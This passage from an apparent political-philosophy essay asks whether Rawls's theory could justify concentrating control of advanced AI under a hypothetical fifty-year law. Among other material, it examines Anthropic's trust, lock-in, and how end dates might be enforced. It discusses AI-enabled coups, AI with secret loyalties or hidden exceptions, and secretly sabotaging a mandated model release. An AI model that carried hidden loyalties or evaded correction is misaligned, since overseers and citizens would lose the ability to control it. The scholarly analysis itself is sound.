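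Some company decisions that look like ordinary product management affect public debate, and therefore the fair value of the political liberties. For example, if most citizens get their news from one company's AI assistant, its managers could decide that the assistant will not mention a strike at the company's data centres.

Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, argues that companies with this much influence should count as part of what Rawls called the basic structure, the main institutions that shape people's chances in life and to which his principles apply. Westerstrand reasons that digital systems profoundly affect people's lives, that their providers have the power to impose these effects, and that regulation alone can't deal with them. Some Rawlsians would instead leave companies outside the basic structure, to protect freedom of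 association, and have the state regulate them.

This dispute matters for many companies, but it hardly affects how we should judge the fifty-year law. If Westerstrand is right, the company has its own duties of justice, but the law gives it unchecked power and does nothing to make it fulfil them. If the other side is right, justice depends on outside regulation, which the law prevents.

### Less liberty now for equal liberty later

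The institutions argument is based on gains in later people's freedom rather than their wealth, so the rule that only liberty can justify restricting liberty doesn't immediately exclude it. Rawls also allows a society to limit equal liberty if it has no other way to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy that liberty, and this exception seems to fit the argument.

Rawls states this exception in three parts of *A Theory of Justice*. Section 26 allows a denial of equal liberty only if it is "essential to change the conditions of civilization" so that people can enjoy these liberties in due course. Section 39 says that it may be necessary to forgo part of certain freedoms in order to transform "a less fortunate society". Section 82 repeats the requirement of necessity and specifies that *everyone* must be able to enjoy the freedoms eventually. Together with his priority rules, these passages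 set five conditions:

- Present circumstances prevent society from establishing the liberties effectively.
- The restriction is necessary and goes no further than it must.
- It leads towards conditions in which nothing will justify it any longer.
- The people with less liberty could accept it, given what would otherwise happen to their freedom.
- Society secures the most central liberties first, where it can.

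The last condition helps the defender somewhat. Rawls thinks unequal political rights might have been permissible in the eighteenth century, while slavery, serfdom and religious intolerance were not. Political rights are thus among the liberties that are easier to justify restricting, and concentrated AI control would mainly affect these rights.

A country just out of a civil war might meet all five conditions. It has no voter roll, few trained judges, and armed gangs outside the polling stations. A temporary council could govern for three years while it disarmed the gangs and prepared an election. People would have no vote during that time, but they couldn't have voted freely anyway.

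The first condition is much harder for working democracies to meet. Their citizens already vote, speak freely and take the government to court, so circumstances plainly allow these liberties. Some of these democracies may not have secured the fair value of the political liberties, but the exception depends on whether a society *can* secure it, and a rich country can't use its own neglect as a reason to take away more political power.

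A better argument is that the most capable AI will soon make free government impossible to maintain. This argument is about defending liberty, whereas Rawls's exception is about building it. But he does allow some defensive restrictions. In one of his examples, hostile religious groups are collecting weapons for a civil war. The government bans the weapons and convicts anyone who has them at home, unless they can prove that someone else put them there. The law may punish some innocent people, but Rawls thinks citizens could still accept it if the penalties were mild, because private armies would threaten their freedom more.

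A law on AI could take a similar form. Parliament might forbid everyone to train models above a certain capability for three years, and let inspectors search data centres without a warrant. Parliament would need good evidence of the danger, and the law would restrict the real protection that warrants provide. But the same rules would apply to everyone, and parliament could repeal them.

Rawls's example offers less support for giving one ministry or company power that nobody can check. Such power is unequal, so it must better protect the freedom of those who lack it. The fifty-year law makes this condition especially hard to meet, because a woman who is forty when the law passes will be ninety when it expires, and many people her age will die before they regain their say.

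Rawls is not entirely clear about whether a restriction of liberty may outlast the people it affects. His references to changing civilization suggest a long process, but he also assumes that "it is always those with the lesser liberty who must be compensated". A long restriction can meet this condition if the people living under it are freer than they would be without it, for instance because a foreign dictator would otherwise conquer their country. If it makes only their grandchildren freer, they are not compensated.

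A defender could reply that people behind the veil of ignorance don't know when they will live, so they might risk being in her position for the sake of centuries of freedom. But similar reasoning would let a society ask early generations to accept extreme poverty so that many later ones could be rich, and Rawls's upper limit on saving forbids this. His insistence on compensating those with less liberty suggests that he would protect the woman similarly.

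The requirement that the restriction eventually end creates a further difficulty. Rawls writes that "we must" make sure a society is moving towards conditions in which it no longer needs such limits. Citizens can't make sure of this if the controller alone decides what they may know and when its power ends. They would need a court or parliament that could inspect the project and stop it early, but then control of AI would no longer be concentrated.

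## Who may decide on behalf of people not yet born

Suppose that just institutions will soon need inspectors who understand AI, and that parliament closes the country's AI inspectorate to pay for a tax cut. The next generation will inherit powerful systems that nobody can check. On Rawls's account, the living have failed in their duty to save. The people they have wronged can't vote, sue or protest, so someone alive today would have to act for them, perhaps against voters' wishes.

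### Rawls on voters who save too little

Rawls takes up this problem in section 45 of *A Theory of Justice*, just after he rejects pure time preference. He accepts that under a democratic constitution the government must follow the wishes of the living, even if they care too little about the future. Once voters have clearly expressed their will in legislation, the government cannot override it "without ceasing to be democratic". In the example, ministers may campaign to reopen the inspectorate, but they may not keep it running on money that parliament refused them.

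He assumes that the vote shows what people think when they are informed and can act together. Saving for the future resembles other public goods. A woman might refuse to send £100 to an inspectorate on her own because it would achieve nothing, yet vote for a tax that makes everyone pay £100, so her private spending doesn't show how much she wants her country to save.

Rawls gives voters the final say because he wants the constitution most likely to produce just and effective laws, not because he thinks voters are wise. He thinks a government with the power to overrule them on saving would normally cause more injustice than it prevented.

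Voters can still be wrong. Rawls calls democracy imperfect procedural justice, meaning that there is an independent standard for the right result but no procedure is certain to reach it. A criminal trial is similar, since a jury can follow every rule and convict an innocent person. Voters may do irreversible damage, committing "grave offenses against other generations" that another form of government might have prevented. The injustice may even be obvious from principles that the country's own judges cite.

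Rawls says a democrat may resist in such cases. He mentions civil disobedience, which is openly and peacefully breaking the law to persuade the majority to change it, and conscientious refusal, which is declining to obey an order one thinks is wrong. A government official may even try to get around the decision. The duty to obey a particular law gives way when the law is unjust enough, and a decision about saving is more open to question because the people it injures are absent. A person stops being a democrat only if she thinks another form of government would be better and works to bring it about.

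It is odd that an official may circumvent a decision that the government may not override. Rawls doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible explanation is that a government that overrides voters claims a power it can use again, while an official who stalls does not. Voters who notice the stalling can also dismiss her and insist on their decision. If the whole cabinet circumvented the same vote, though, that would be hard to distinguish from overriding it.

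### What a laboratory or an official may do

Rawls was not writing about AI companies, and much of what they do for future generations needs no special justification under his theory. A company that withholds a model or slows its research usually isn't defying anyone, because no law requires it to move faster.

The case changes if parliament orders the company to release a biology model to every hospital within a month, and the engineers believe the model would help people make a dangerous virus. They could refuse openly, publish their reasons and accept the fine, or they could pretend to comply and deliver a crippled version. Parliament can respond to an open refusal, but secret sabotage takes the decision away from voters without their knowledge.

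An official can make a similar choice. Before the inspectorate closes, an inspector whose minister wants a quick approval might insist on every test the law still requires and send her findings to parliament. This slows the policy down, but parliament can still repeal the tests.

Taking control is different. The head of a security agency might move the country's most capable AI to a site only his staff can enter, and tell ministers he will return it when humanity is ready. Even if he says he is still a democrat and would never want to run the schools, he now prefers rule by his agency to rule by voters wherever AI matters, and he is working to keep his agency in charge. If AI matters to policing, war and most of the economy, he has crossed Rawls's line.

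Supporters of the fifty-year law could reply that they haven't crossed that line, since a parliament would pass the law by an ordinary vote. This is true on the first day, but voters who have changed their minds by the tenth year can't get their power back, and Rawls's reason for trusting an electorate applies to them too. The law also excludes some of the people it is meant to serve, since someone born a year after it passes will be 49 when it expires.

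Resistance of any kind is also justified only against an injustice. Voters who merely decline to make their descendants richer have wronged nobody, so an official who accepts the wealth argument has no right to bypass them. She has a stronger case if the voters are about to leave the next generation without working courts or cause irreparable damage.

Going beyond what Rawls permits doesn't by itself prove that the agency head is mistaken. Rawls defends democracy as the system most likely to produce just laws, so a reply to someone who thinks a guardian would do better has to compare the laws each would be likely to produce.

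### The case for overriding voters

In *System of Justice as an Intergenerational Asset*, Kobayashi gives one reason to distrust voters. People behind the veil of ignorance agree to save, but once the veil lifts and they know they are alive now, they do better by saving nothing. Rules that protect the poor survive the same temptation because most people could become poor and would strongly resist a rich minority that tried to abolish welfare, but the people who would resist an end to saving haven't been born. He calls the savings rule time-inconsistent, meaning people can agree to it in advance but will go back on it later. He takes growing public debt and slow progress on global warming as signs that concern for descendants is weak.

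Kobayashi assumes that Rawls's citizens are selfish, but Rawls assumes self-interest only in the imaginary people who choose the principles of justice. He expects citizens who grow up under just institutions to want to act justly. This doesn't refute Kobayashi's argument, because real voters often behave more like Kobayashi's citizens than like Rawls's.

A more ambitious case comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or the key one, of our time. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, examine how it fits with democracy and with legitimacy, meaning a government's right to rule. Even a fairly conservative estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10,000 for every person alive. Longtermists can then argue as follows:

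1. When enough is at stake, good consequences outweigh values such as democracy and legitimacy.
2. When a choice of institutions affects the long-term future, that much is at stake.
3. So in choosing such institutions we should look mainly at the consequences.

The first premise has support in political philosophy. Barrett and Schmidt cite the philosopher John Halstead, who argues that under nearly all major theories of democracy, very high stakes can outweigh the value of democratic procedure. They also cite Ross Mittiga, who thinks that a grave enough emergency legitimizes measures that would be illegitimate in normal times, and that climate change may be a lasting emergency of this kind.

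The argument supports overriding voters only if doing so would produce better consequences. It also conflicts with the common theories of legitimacy, which derive the right to rule from the consent of the governed, from reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, or from a fair democratic procedure. A group that seized control of AI for the sake of future generations would meet none of these conditions with respect to people now alive.

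A defender might answer that future people belong among the governed, so a democracy that ignores them isn't very democratic either. Some philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and others that everyone subject to it should. Both principles seem to include people who will live in 2150, but Barrett and Schmidt report a doubt about each. The non-identity problem makes it unclear whether a decision affects people who would not otherwise have existed. Ludvig Beckman argues that the living can't rule over future people, who can repeal any laws they inherit.

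Beckman's point seems right about a tax, but it fails for a controller of AI whom later people can't remove, because that controller would rule over them. If ruling requires legitimacy, the controller would need it from people who can't yet give it, and seizing power in their name wouldn't provide it. This objection therefore gets stronger the longer the control would last.

### Trustees whom nobody can dismiss

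The trustee of an orphan's inheritance knows that the orphan can sue him at eighteen, but someone who appoints himself trustee for the people of the twenty-second century will be dead before any of them can complain. He can also attribute any wish he likes to them. One such trustee might claim that they would want AI as soon as possible, and another that they would want it delayed for thirty years, but neither will ever hear from them.

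Trustees are also living people with their own interests. A founder who takes control of AI for the sake of her great-grandchildren may become very rich, and nobody can overtake her. Kobayashi's argument applies to her at least as well as to voters. If selfish voters abandon the savings rule because the people who would object have not been born, a selfish trustee can abandon it for the same reason, and can exploit the living too.

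Barrett and Schmidt ask whether longtermism could become an ideology that excuses bad arrangements in the name of a glorious future. The worry applies even if longtermism is true, because a sincere trustee may still notice evidence for keeping her job more readily than evidence against it.

The little evidence on government performance favours democracies. Elections push politicians to think about the next few years, but authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, as some defenders of authoritarian climate policy admit. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt, by Roman Krznaric, to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it finds a strong positive correlation with democracy. The correlation can't show that democracy is the cause, since democracies also tend to be richer. Also, none of these governments had anything like sole control of advanced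 AI.

The Condorcet jury theorem also offers a mathematical argument for letting voters decide. It concerns people who vote independently on a question with a right answer. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the figure falls to about 16%. The theorem therefore supports letting voters decide only if ordinary people are better than a coin toss at judging what the future needs and don't all make the same mistake, and a shared bias towards the present would break both conditions.

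Barrett and Schmidt suggest that nobody, experts included, may be much good at predicting the distant future. In that case, the wider range of views in a large electorate becomes more valuable, and the case for letting experts decide is weaker. For AI, this seems at least as likely as experts being better predictors, given how much the specialists disagree.

Someone who wants to overrule voters for the sake of future generations therefore lacks the evidence that Rawls's comparison requires, although voters may not always treat the future better.

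### Commissioners and committees

A country can give future people a spokesperson without giving anyone the power to overrule voters. Barrett and Schmidt note that some places already have ombudspersons for the future, who investigate complaints or speak on future people's behalf.

Wales has gone further than most countries. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner who can review how public bodies account for the long term and recommend changes. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or decides on an alternative, and it must publish its response. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against a planned motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister gave the motorway's cost and environmental harm as his reasons, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition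 mattered.

Offices that represent future generations are easy to weaken. Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations in 2008, then from 2012 made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman. A defender of concentrated AI control may see this as proof that mild measures fail. But if parliament could never weaken the office, nobody could correct a commissioner who turned out to be foolish or corrupt.

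A parliamentary committee for the future is less independent but can have more influence, because its members also vote on laws. It could call the head of an AI company to give evidence, or require ministers to explain what a bill would do in thirty years. In the opening example, a committee could publish an estimate of how much closing the inspectorate would harm later people, and a commissioner could demand a public answer. Parliament might still close the inspectorate. These offices can remedy ignorance and inattention, but they cannot stop a majority that understands the harm and prefers the tax cut. Against such a majority, Rawls permits persuasion and the forms of resistance already described.

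### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

AI companies can also appoint their own trustees. The leading example in 2026 is Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, which presumably includes people not yet born.

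Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the law lets directors consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock and gave it to a five-seat trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects some of the directors, and the company must notify it before certain major changes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, states that the directors whom the trust can elect and remove will make up a majority of the board.

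The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to act through the directors. It also shares power with the company's seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a single special share. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus gives each founder one vote on how to use that share, and starts a process for ending the arrangement if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Most people who want to keep power for the sake of future generations would make a similar claim about themselves, and it would sometimes be true.

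The trust may also be entitled to a majority of board seats without having a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October, before the share sale, that one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties.

The trustees' independence has limits too. The company's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and Anthropic says they consult the company when choosing them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. The move may have been proper, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy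 it.

It is also uncertain how firmly the trust is protected. According to the 2023 statement, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard for an experiment that might go wrong. The trust agreement was still secret in early October, when loops called for its publication. After reading the registration statement, the commentator thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the company is unwilling to slow down unless its competitors do. If he is right about that, even conscientious trustees can do only a little for people not yet born while competitors press ahead.

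Still, a trust like this is much easier to defend than an agency head who takes exclusive control of a country's AI. It restrains a company's investors but takes no power from voters, since Anthropic remains subject to the law and a parliament that disagreed with the trustees could regulate the company. The trustees may restrict one company for the sake of future people without being elected, much as a charity's trustees may run it without being elected.

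If the fifty-year law gave that company sole control of AI, the same trustees would become something like a government. They would have the final say over a technology that shapes everyone's lives, and no citizen, living or unborn, could vote them out.

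## Whether concentrated control would leave later generations just institutions

Suppose the company's trustees keep their word and hand control of AI to parliament fifty years after the law passes. By then, nearly every working judge and regulator has worked only under that law. None of them has ruled against the company or inspected its systems, and the new minister for AI can't find anyone to hire who knows how to inspect them.

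Rawls's savings principle covers the loss of just institutions as well as losses of money. He writes that each generation must preserve the gains of culture and civilization and keep its just institutions intact. A generation that built many power stations but let its courts stop working would have failed its successors. So concentrated control of AI could damage the institutions that, according to the institutions argument, it protects.

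### The argument from inheritance

Rawls never applied this duty to AI, but the argument needs only a few steps beyond his text:

1. The living owe the next generation working just institutions, including those they inherited themselves.
2. Institutions work only if people can use them to stop the powerful. A right that no court can enforce protects nobody.
3. Concentrated AI control takes this ability away for as long as it lasts, at least wherever AI matters.
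4. If later people can't get the ability back, the living have left them less than they received.
5. Extra wealth doesn't make up for the loss, because Rawls ranks the basic liberties above income.

Much depends on whether later generations could recover the powers they lost to concentrated control. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because parliament kept postponing the vote during the war, a year at a time. The country voted once Germany had surrendered, and the government lost. Voters had gone years without the power to remove their government, but the next generation inherited that power intact.

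*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

Barrett and Schmidt note that institutions tend to persist, and that former colonies still struggle with the dysfunctional ones their colonizers installed. People who benefit from unequal power shape the rules to keep it. But good institutions persist too, which helps to explain Britain's quick recovery, so we can't predict from persistence alone whether a country would have just institutions after a period of concentrated AI control.

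Defenders of concentrated control can also reply that just institutions are in danger even if control stays divided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that free government has a 70% chance of surviving the arrival of the most capable AI under divided control. A single democratic controller has a 90% chance of keeping dictators out and, if it succeeds, a 60% chance of then giving up its own power. Later generations would have a 54% chance of living under free government with the controller, compared with 70% without it. The controller would have to be about 78% likely to step down before it improved their chances. If free government had only a 30% chance under divided control, a 34% chance of the controller stepping down would be enough.

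A defender of concentrated control therefore has to show both that free government is fragile and that the controller would give up power. These figures also leave out what people lose in the meantime, which Rawls would count.

### How AI could make rulers harder to remove

Rulers who don't face elections usually fall because other people stop cooperating. Soldiers refuse to fire, workers strike, or the ruler dies and his deputies fight over the succession. AI could make each of these less likely, which could lead to lock-in, where a set of rulers, rules or values becomes very hard for later generations to change.

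Robotic soldiers would not refuse illegal orders, as Aschenbrenner's argument implied. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another restraint that automation would weaken. A government can't antagonize its security forces too much, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Robots would have no family ties to the population that could lead them to do either.

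AI could also stop opposition before it starts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that governments already use AI for video surveillance and that researchers are testing it for lie detection. Today, a secret police force needs thousands of people to read everyone's messages, and any of them might leak a file or warn a friend. Software could do the same work with a few people supervising it.

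A ruler's supporters or successors may also change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could avoid this by storing its values in AI systems and copying them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed the idea in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Digital information can survive indefinitely if computers keep several copies and correct any errors, so an AI could preserve a detailed set of goals without the drift that occurs when parents teach children. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions run by AGI could pursue such goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that no rival can overthrow the institution.

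Finally, rulers might no longer need people's labour. Huang and Manning give this need as one reason why governments listen to citizens, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could well become autocratic without it. A general strike can bring down a government today because it cuts off services such as electricity. If machines ran the power stations, strikers would lose their wages without cutting off the power.

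These changes would help a dictator keep power, but they would also help someone inside a democracy take it. Forethought's summary of *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development. Concentrating control of AI creates this exclusive access by design. The people who set up a national project may sincerely intend to return its power, but one well-placed official with other plans could prevent them.

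### Doubts about lock-in

Some writers expect AI to make dictators less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states rely on the threat of punishment, which doesn't work on an autonomous AI that develops in unpredictable ways. These states would also face growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs to AI and had little reason to support the government. Those citizens offer some hope of restoring just institutions if they can still organize, but a dictator's loss of control to an AI would not in itself restore the courts.

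*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution. It cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. These cases make a revolt plausible, but not its success, since the British government put down both movements with human soldiers and judges. The paper also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a powerful pro-AI bloc.

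The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could determine the far future, and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since given a fuller account, but nobody has observed a locked-in society, and a claim about trillions of years is hard to test.

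The argument from inheritance does not depend on a timescale of trillions of years. If a controller holds power for sixty years and then falls, two generations will have grown up without the just institutions they were owed, even if later generations regain them.

### Growth without democracy

Governments have often asked people to give up political power for a while so that the country could develop. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tested whether democracy affects economic growth, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only if several sources agreed, and found 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

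A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because countries tend to become democratic during a slump, and some of the later growth may just be recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used three methods:

- They compared countries that democratized with those that didn't, allowing for each country's recent output and its permanent peculiarities. Democracy raised output per person by about 20% over 25 years.
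- They modelled which countries were likely to democratize, given their recent output, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. This gave 20–25%.
- They used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, which push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. This gave about 25%.

A gain of 20% over 25 years is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no support for the common claim that democracy holds back poor countries. Earlier research was much more divided, and a 2005 review put the net effect at zero or below. But Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results from three methods with different weaknesses, which makes it hard to maintain that people generally have to give up their votes to get rich.

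This evidence applies only partly to AI. Democracies seem to have grown faster partly because they invested more in schools and health. If AI did most of the work, healthy and educated citizens would add less to output, and democracy's economic advantage might shrink. A ruler would also have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals. The study also compares whole political systems, while concentrated control of AI could exist in a country that still held elections, a combination that none of the 175 countries had.

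### How often autocracies end in democracy

Under Rawls's principle, the institutions a dictatorship leaves behind matter even if it makes the country rich. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group a country's leaders come from and who influences them. Iran's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 therefore count as two regimes, although the country was never democratic in between.

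Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. So fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Transitions to democracy have become more likely since the end of the Cold War. They are less likely when a regime ends in violence or is personalist, meaning that one person has wide discretion over policy and appointments. An AI project that answers to its founder would be more like a personalist regime than a project run by a board whose members can outvote one another would be.

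Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined the causes of all democratizations since 1800. Theories in which rulers deliberately share or surrender power, for instance to prevent a revolution, may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy but made mistakes that weakened their hold on power, such as calling an election they wrongly expected to win.

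Anyone who relies on a controller of AI to step down is therefore hoping for the less common kind of transition. The more common kind, which results from rulers' mistakes, may become rarer, since a ruler with excellent surveillance and advice from highly capable AI would probably make fewer of them.

Autocratic regimes in the data lasted about 14 years on average, which corresponds to a 7% chance of falling in any given year. At that rate, a regime has about a 3% chance of lasting fifty years. If AI cut the yearly chance of falling to 1%, the chance of lasting fifty years would rise to about 60%. Real regimes don't face a constant risk, but the calculation shows why past dictatorships may be a poor guide to how long a future one would last.

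### South Korea and Taiwan

People who argue that development should come before democracy often cite South Korea and Taiwan. Both grew extremely fast under authoritarian governments, then became stable democracies with independent courts. People born there in 1990 inherited wealth and free institutions, as defenders of concentrated AI control promise future generations will.

The rulers of South Korea and Taiwan called their power temporary. The officers who seized power in South Korea in 1961 promised to hand it back to civilians once their work was done. Their leader, Park Chung-hee, instead left the army, had himself elected president and in 1972 imposed a constitution that let him stay indefinitely. Taiwan's government ruled under "Temporary Provisions" that suspended parts of the constitution during the conflict with the Communists. They took effect in 1948 and remained in force until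 1991.

South Korea's transition depended on checks that AI could weaken. Park's own intelligence chief shot him in 1979. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, took over, and in 1987 huge crowds demanded direct presidential elections. Chun considered sending in the army but gave way. He had to worry about whether his soldiers would obey, what the United States would do, and how a modern economy would run while students and office workers were protesting.

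Taiwan is a better case for the defenders, because its ruling party gave up its monopoly on power more willingly. But the party could expect to win free elections, and it held the presidency until 2000. A company that gave up sole control of AI could not expect to win it back in an election.

People also remember both countries because they turned out well. The data on 280 regimes include many that promised development but left neither wealth nor freedom.

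### Emergency powers

Emergency powers are a closer parallel to temporary control of AI, because democracies use them and usually mean to end them. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. Governments declare emergencies when a country is already in trouble, so the trouble may have caused some of the decline. The finding is still a reason not to assume that leaders will voluntarily give up power granted to them in a crisis.

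### An interim coalition

Defenders who take these dangers seriously propose limits in advance. In its note on AGI and world government, Forethought tentatively recommends that any coalition building AGI govern the project under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years. Nobody yet knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, and people would do better after more thought and with help from AI. Forethought claims only that the risk of a project turning into a world government makes such features more desirable, and accepts that other considerations could outweigh them.

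Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations for permanent agreements began in 1969, and the permanent agreements came into force in 1973. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat shows that a leading power can keep such a promise, but the United States also had a reason to keep it, because a global telephone network is worth little unless other countries build ground stations and send their calls through it. A project whose AI could do nearly all useful work would need its partners less each year, so they would have the least bargaining power just when the interim term ran out.

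The coalition's membership offers some protection because, Forethought argues, if one government becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. That would be hard under MacAskill's draft if the authoritarian government were the American one, which could make most decisions alone. Citizens also may not always insist on getting their power back. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was still 31%.

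Some AI safety researchers give a bolder version of the reply. They accept that a small group may have to act alone to prevent a catastrophe, as long as it then leaves the long-term future for others to decide. The group would not impose its own moral opinions, and would leave the large questions to some process in which people's values could keep developing.

This is a better aim than permanent rule, but later generations can't inherit a founder's good intentions. She may die, or a deputy with different intentions may push her aside. Even a sincere founder has to decide who takes part in the process and when it is safe to begin, and both decisions affect the result. Rawls's principle requires the living to hand on institutions, so the promise must also bind the deputy.

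### Who could enforce the end date

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought draws on him in proposing that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless someone renews them. It matters who has to act to extend or end an arrangement. In wartime Britain, parliament had to vote every year to postpone the election again. In Taiwan, the power to end the Temporary Provisions lay with a national assembly whose members had been elected in 1947 and mostly kept their seats for four decades without reelection. A rule that control of AI ends unless a newly elected parliament extends it would be much safer than a rule that it continues until the project's own board ends it.

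If AI can do ten years of research in one, a five-year term of concentrated control might also outlast both the danger that justified it and everyone's ability to end it. Forethought suggests that some laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Inspectors would then have to measure the project's computing, which is harder than tracking elapsed time.

An expiry date still needs someone able to enforce it against a project that refuses to leave. The possible enforcers have different weaknesses.

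Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the most advanced chips or the machines that make them, and could stop deliveries if the project continued past its term. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power in the early stages of very rapid AI progress, and suggests that democratic allies build more data centres and chip factories of their own to strengthen their position. The threat would no longer work once the project could make its own chips. Taiwan also isn't among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan.

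*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving every person a unique key to a portion of a country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. Citizens could withhold this computing power much as workers can withhold their labour. If 60 million out of 100 million people let their keys lapse, the project would lose 60% of the computing power covered by the scheme. But the keys work only as long as the machines require them, and someone with soldiers at the data centre could replace the machines.

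*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. The technology that makes lock-in possible might therefore also enforce an end to the controllers' term, if developers built the project's AI to refuse their orders after that date. Forethought similarly wants rules that require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, backed by testing and by security that limits even senior executives' access. Outsiders would have to verify that the AI contained no hidden exception. They would also need a lawful way to correct a badly chosen rule, but a controller might abuse that process.

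No single enforcer seems reliable, so a credible arrangement would need several independent ones. Forethought recommends, for instance, that armies buy AI from more than one provider and that several branches of government oversee it.

The people in charge also need a reason to leave. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of personalist leaders suffered exile, prison or death immediately after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in regimes run by a dominant party. Leaders who expect this have a strong reason to stay. An arrangement could promise its officials legal protection if they leave on time, although a promise that covered serious crimes would make those crimes less risky to commit. Party leaders who lost power to a democracy had an 80% chance of avoiding all three fates, compared with 36% if another autocracy replaced them. Strong courts can thus make it safer for rulers to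 leave, which is another reason to keep them working during the interim.

Parliament also needs people who can take over. An interim law could let courts hear cases about AI from the first day, with a few narrow exceptions, and could place public inspectors inside the project. When the term ended, the country would have judges and inspectors with years of experience. Such a law would also concentrate much less power than a defender of concentrated control might want.

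### Signs that the promise is failing

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur in democracies too. Rulers centralize information, for example, and weaken the electorate, the courts and the media. They often keep these institutions in existence because they are useful for managing rivals and citizens, so the mere survival of elections and courts proves little. For an interim AI project, more useful warning signs would be:

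- The project changes the condition for ending its rule after meeting the old one. A danger that was supposed to pass once rivals signed a treaty now lasts until they have given up all their computers.
- Inspectors lose access they used to have, and parliament has to rely on the project's own reports.
- Police or army units replace human commanders with systems that take instructions only from the project.
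- The project starts to make for itself whatever its partners could have withheld, such as chips.
- Courts and committees still meet, but for years none of their decisions about AI has gone against the project.

Any of these could have an innocent explanation. Inspectors might lose access for a month because of a real security breach, and a project might build a chip factory because it needs more chips. People who want to believe the explanation will find it easy to wait another year, while the means of enforcement get weaker. The founding agreement could avoid some of this delay by setting the response in advance. For example, if inspectors missed two visits in a row, chip deliveries would stop until inspections resumed.

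The fifty-year law provides for no inspectors and no renewal vote, so citizens' first clear sign of failure might be that the company was still in charge in the fifty-first year.

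## Whether the limits still hold when human survival is at stake

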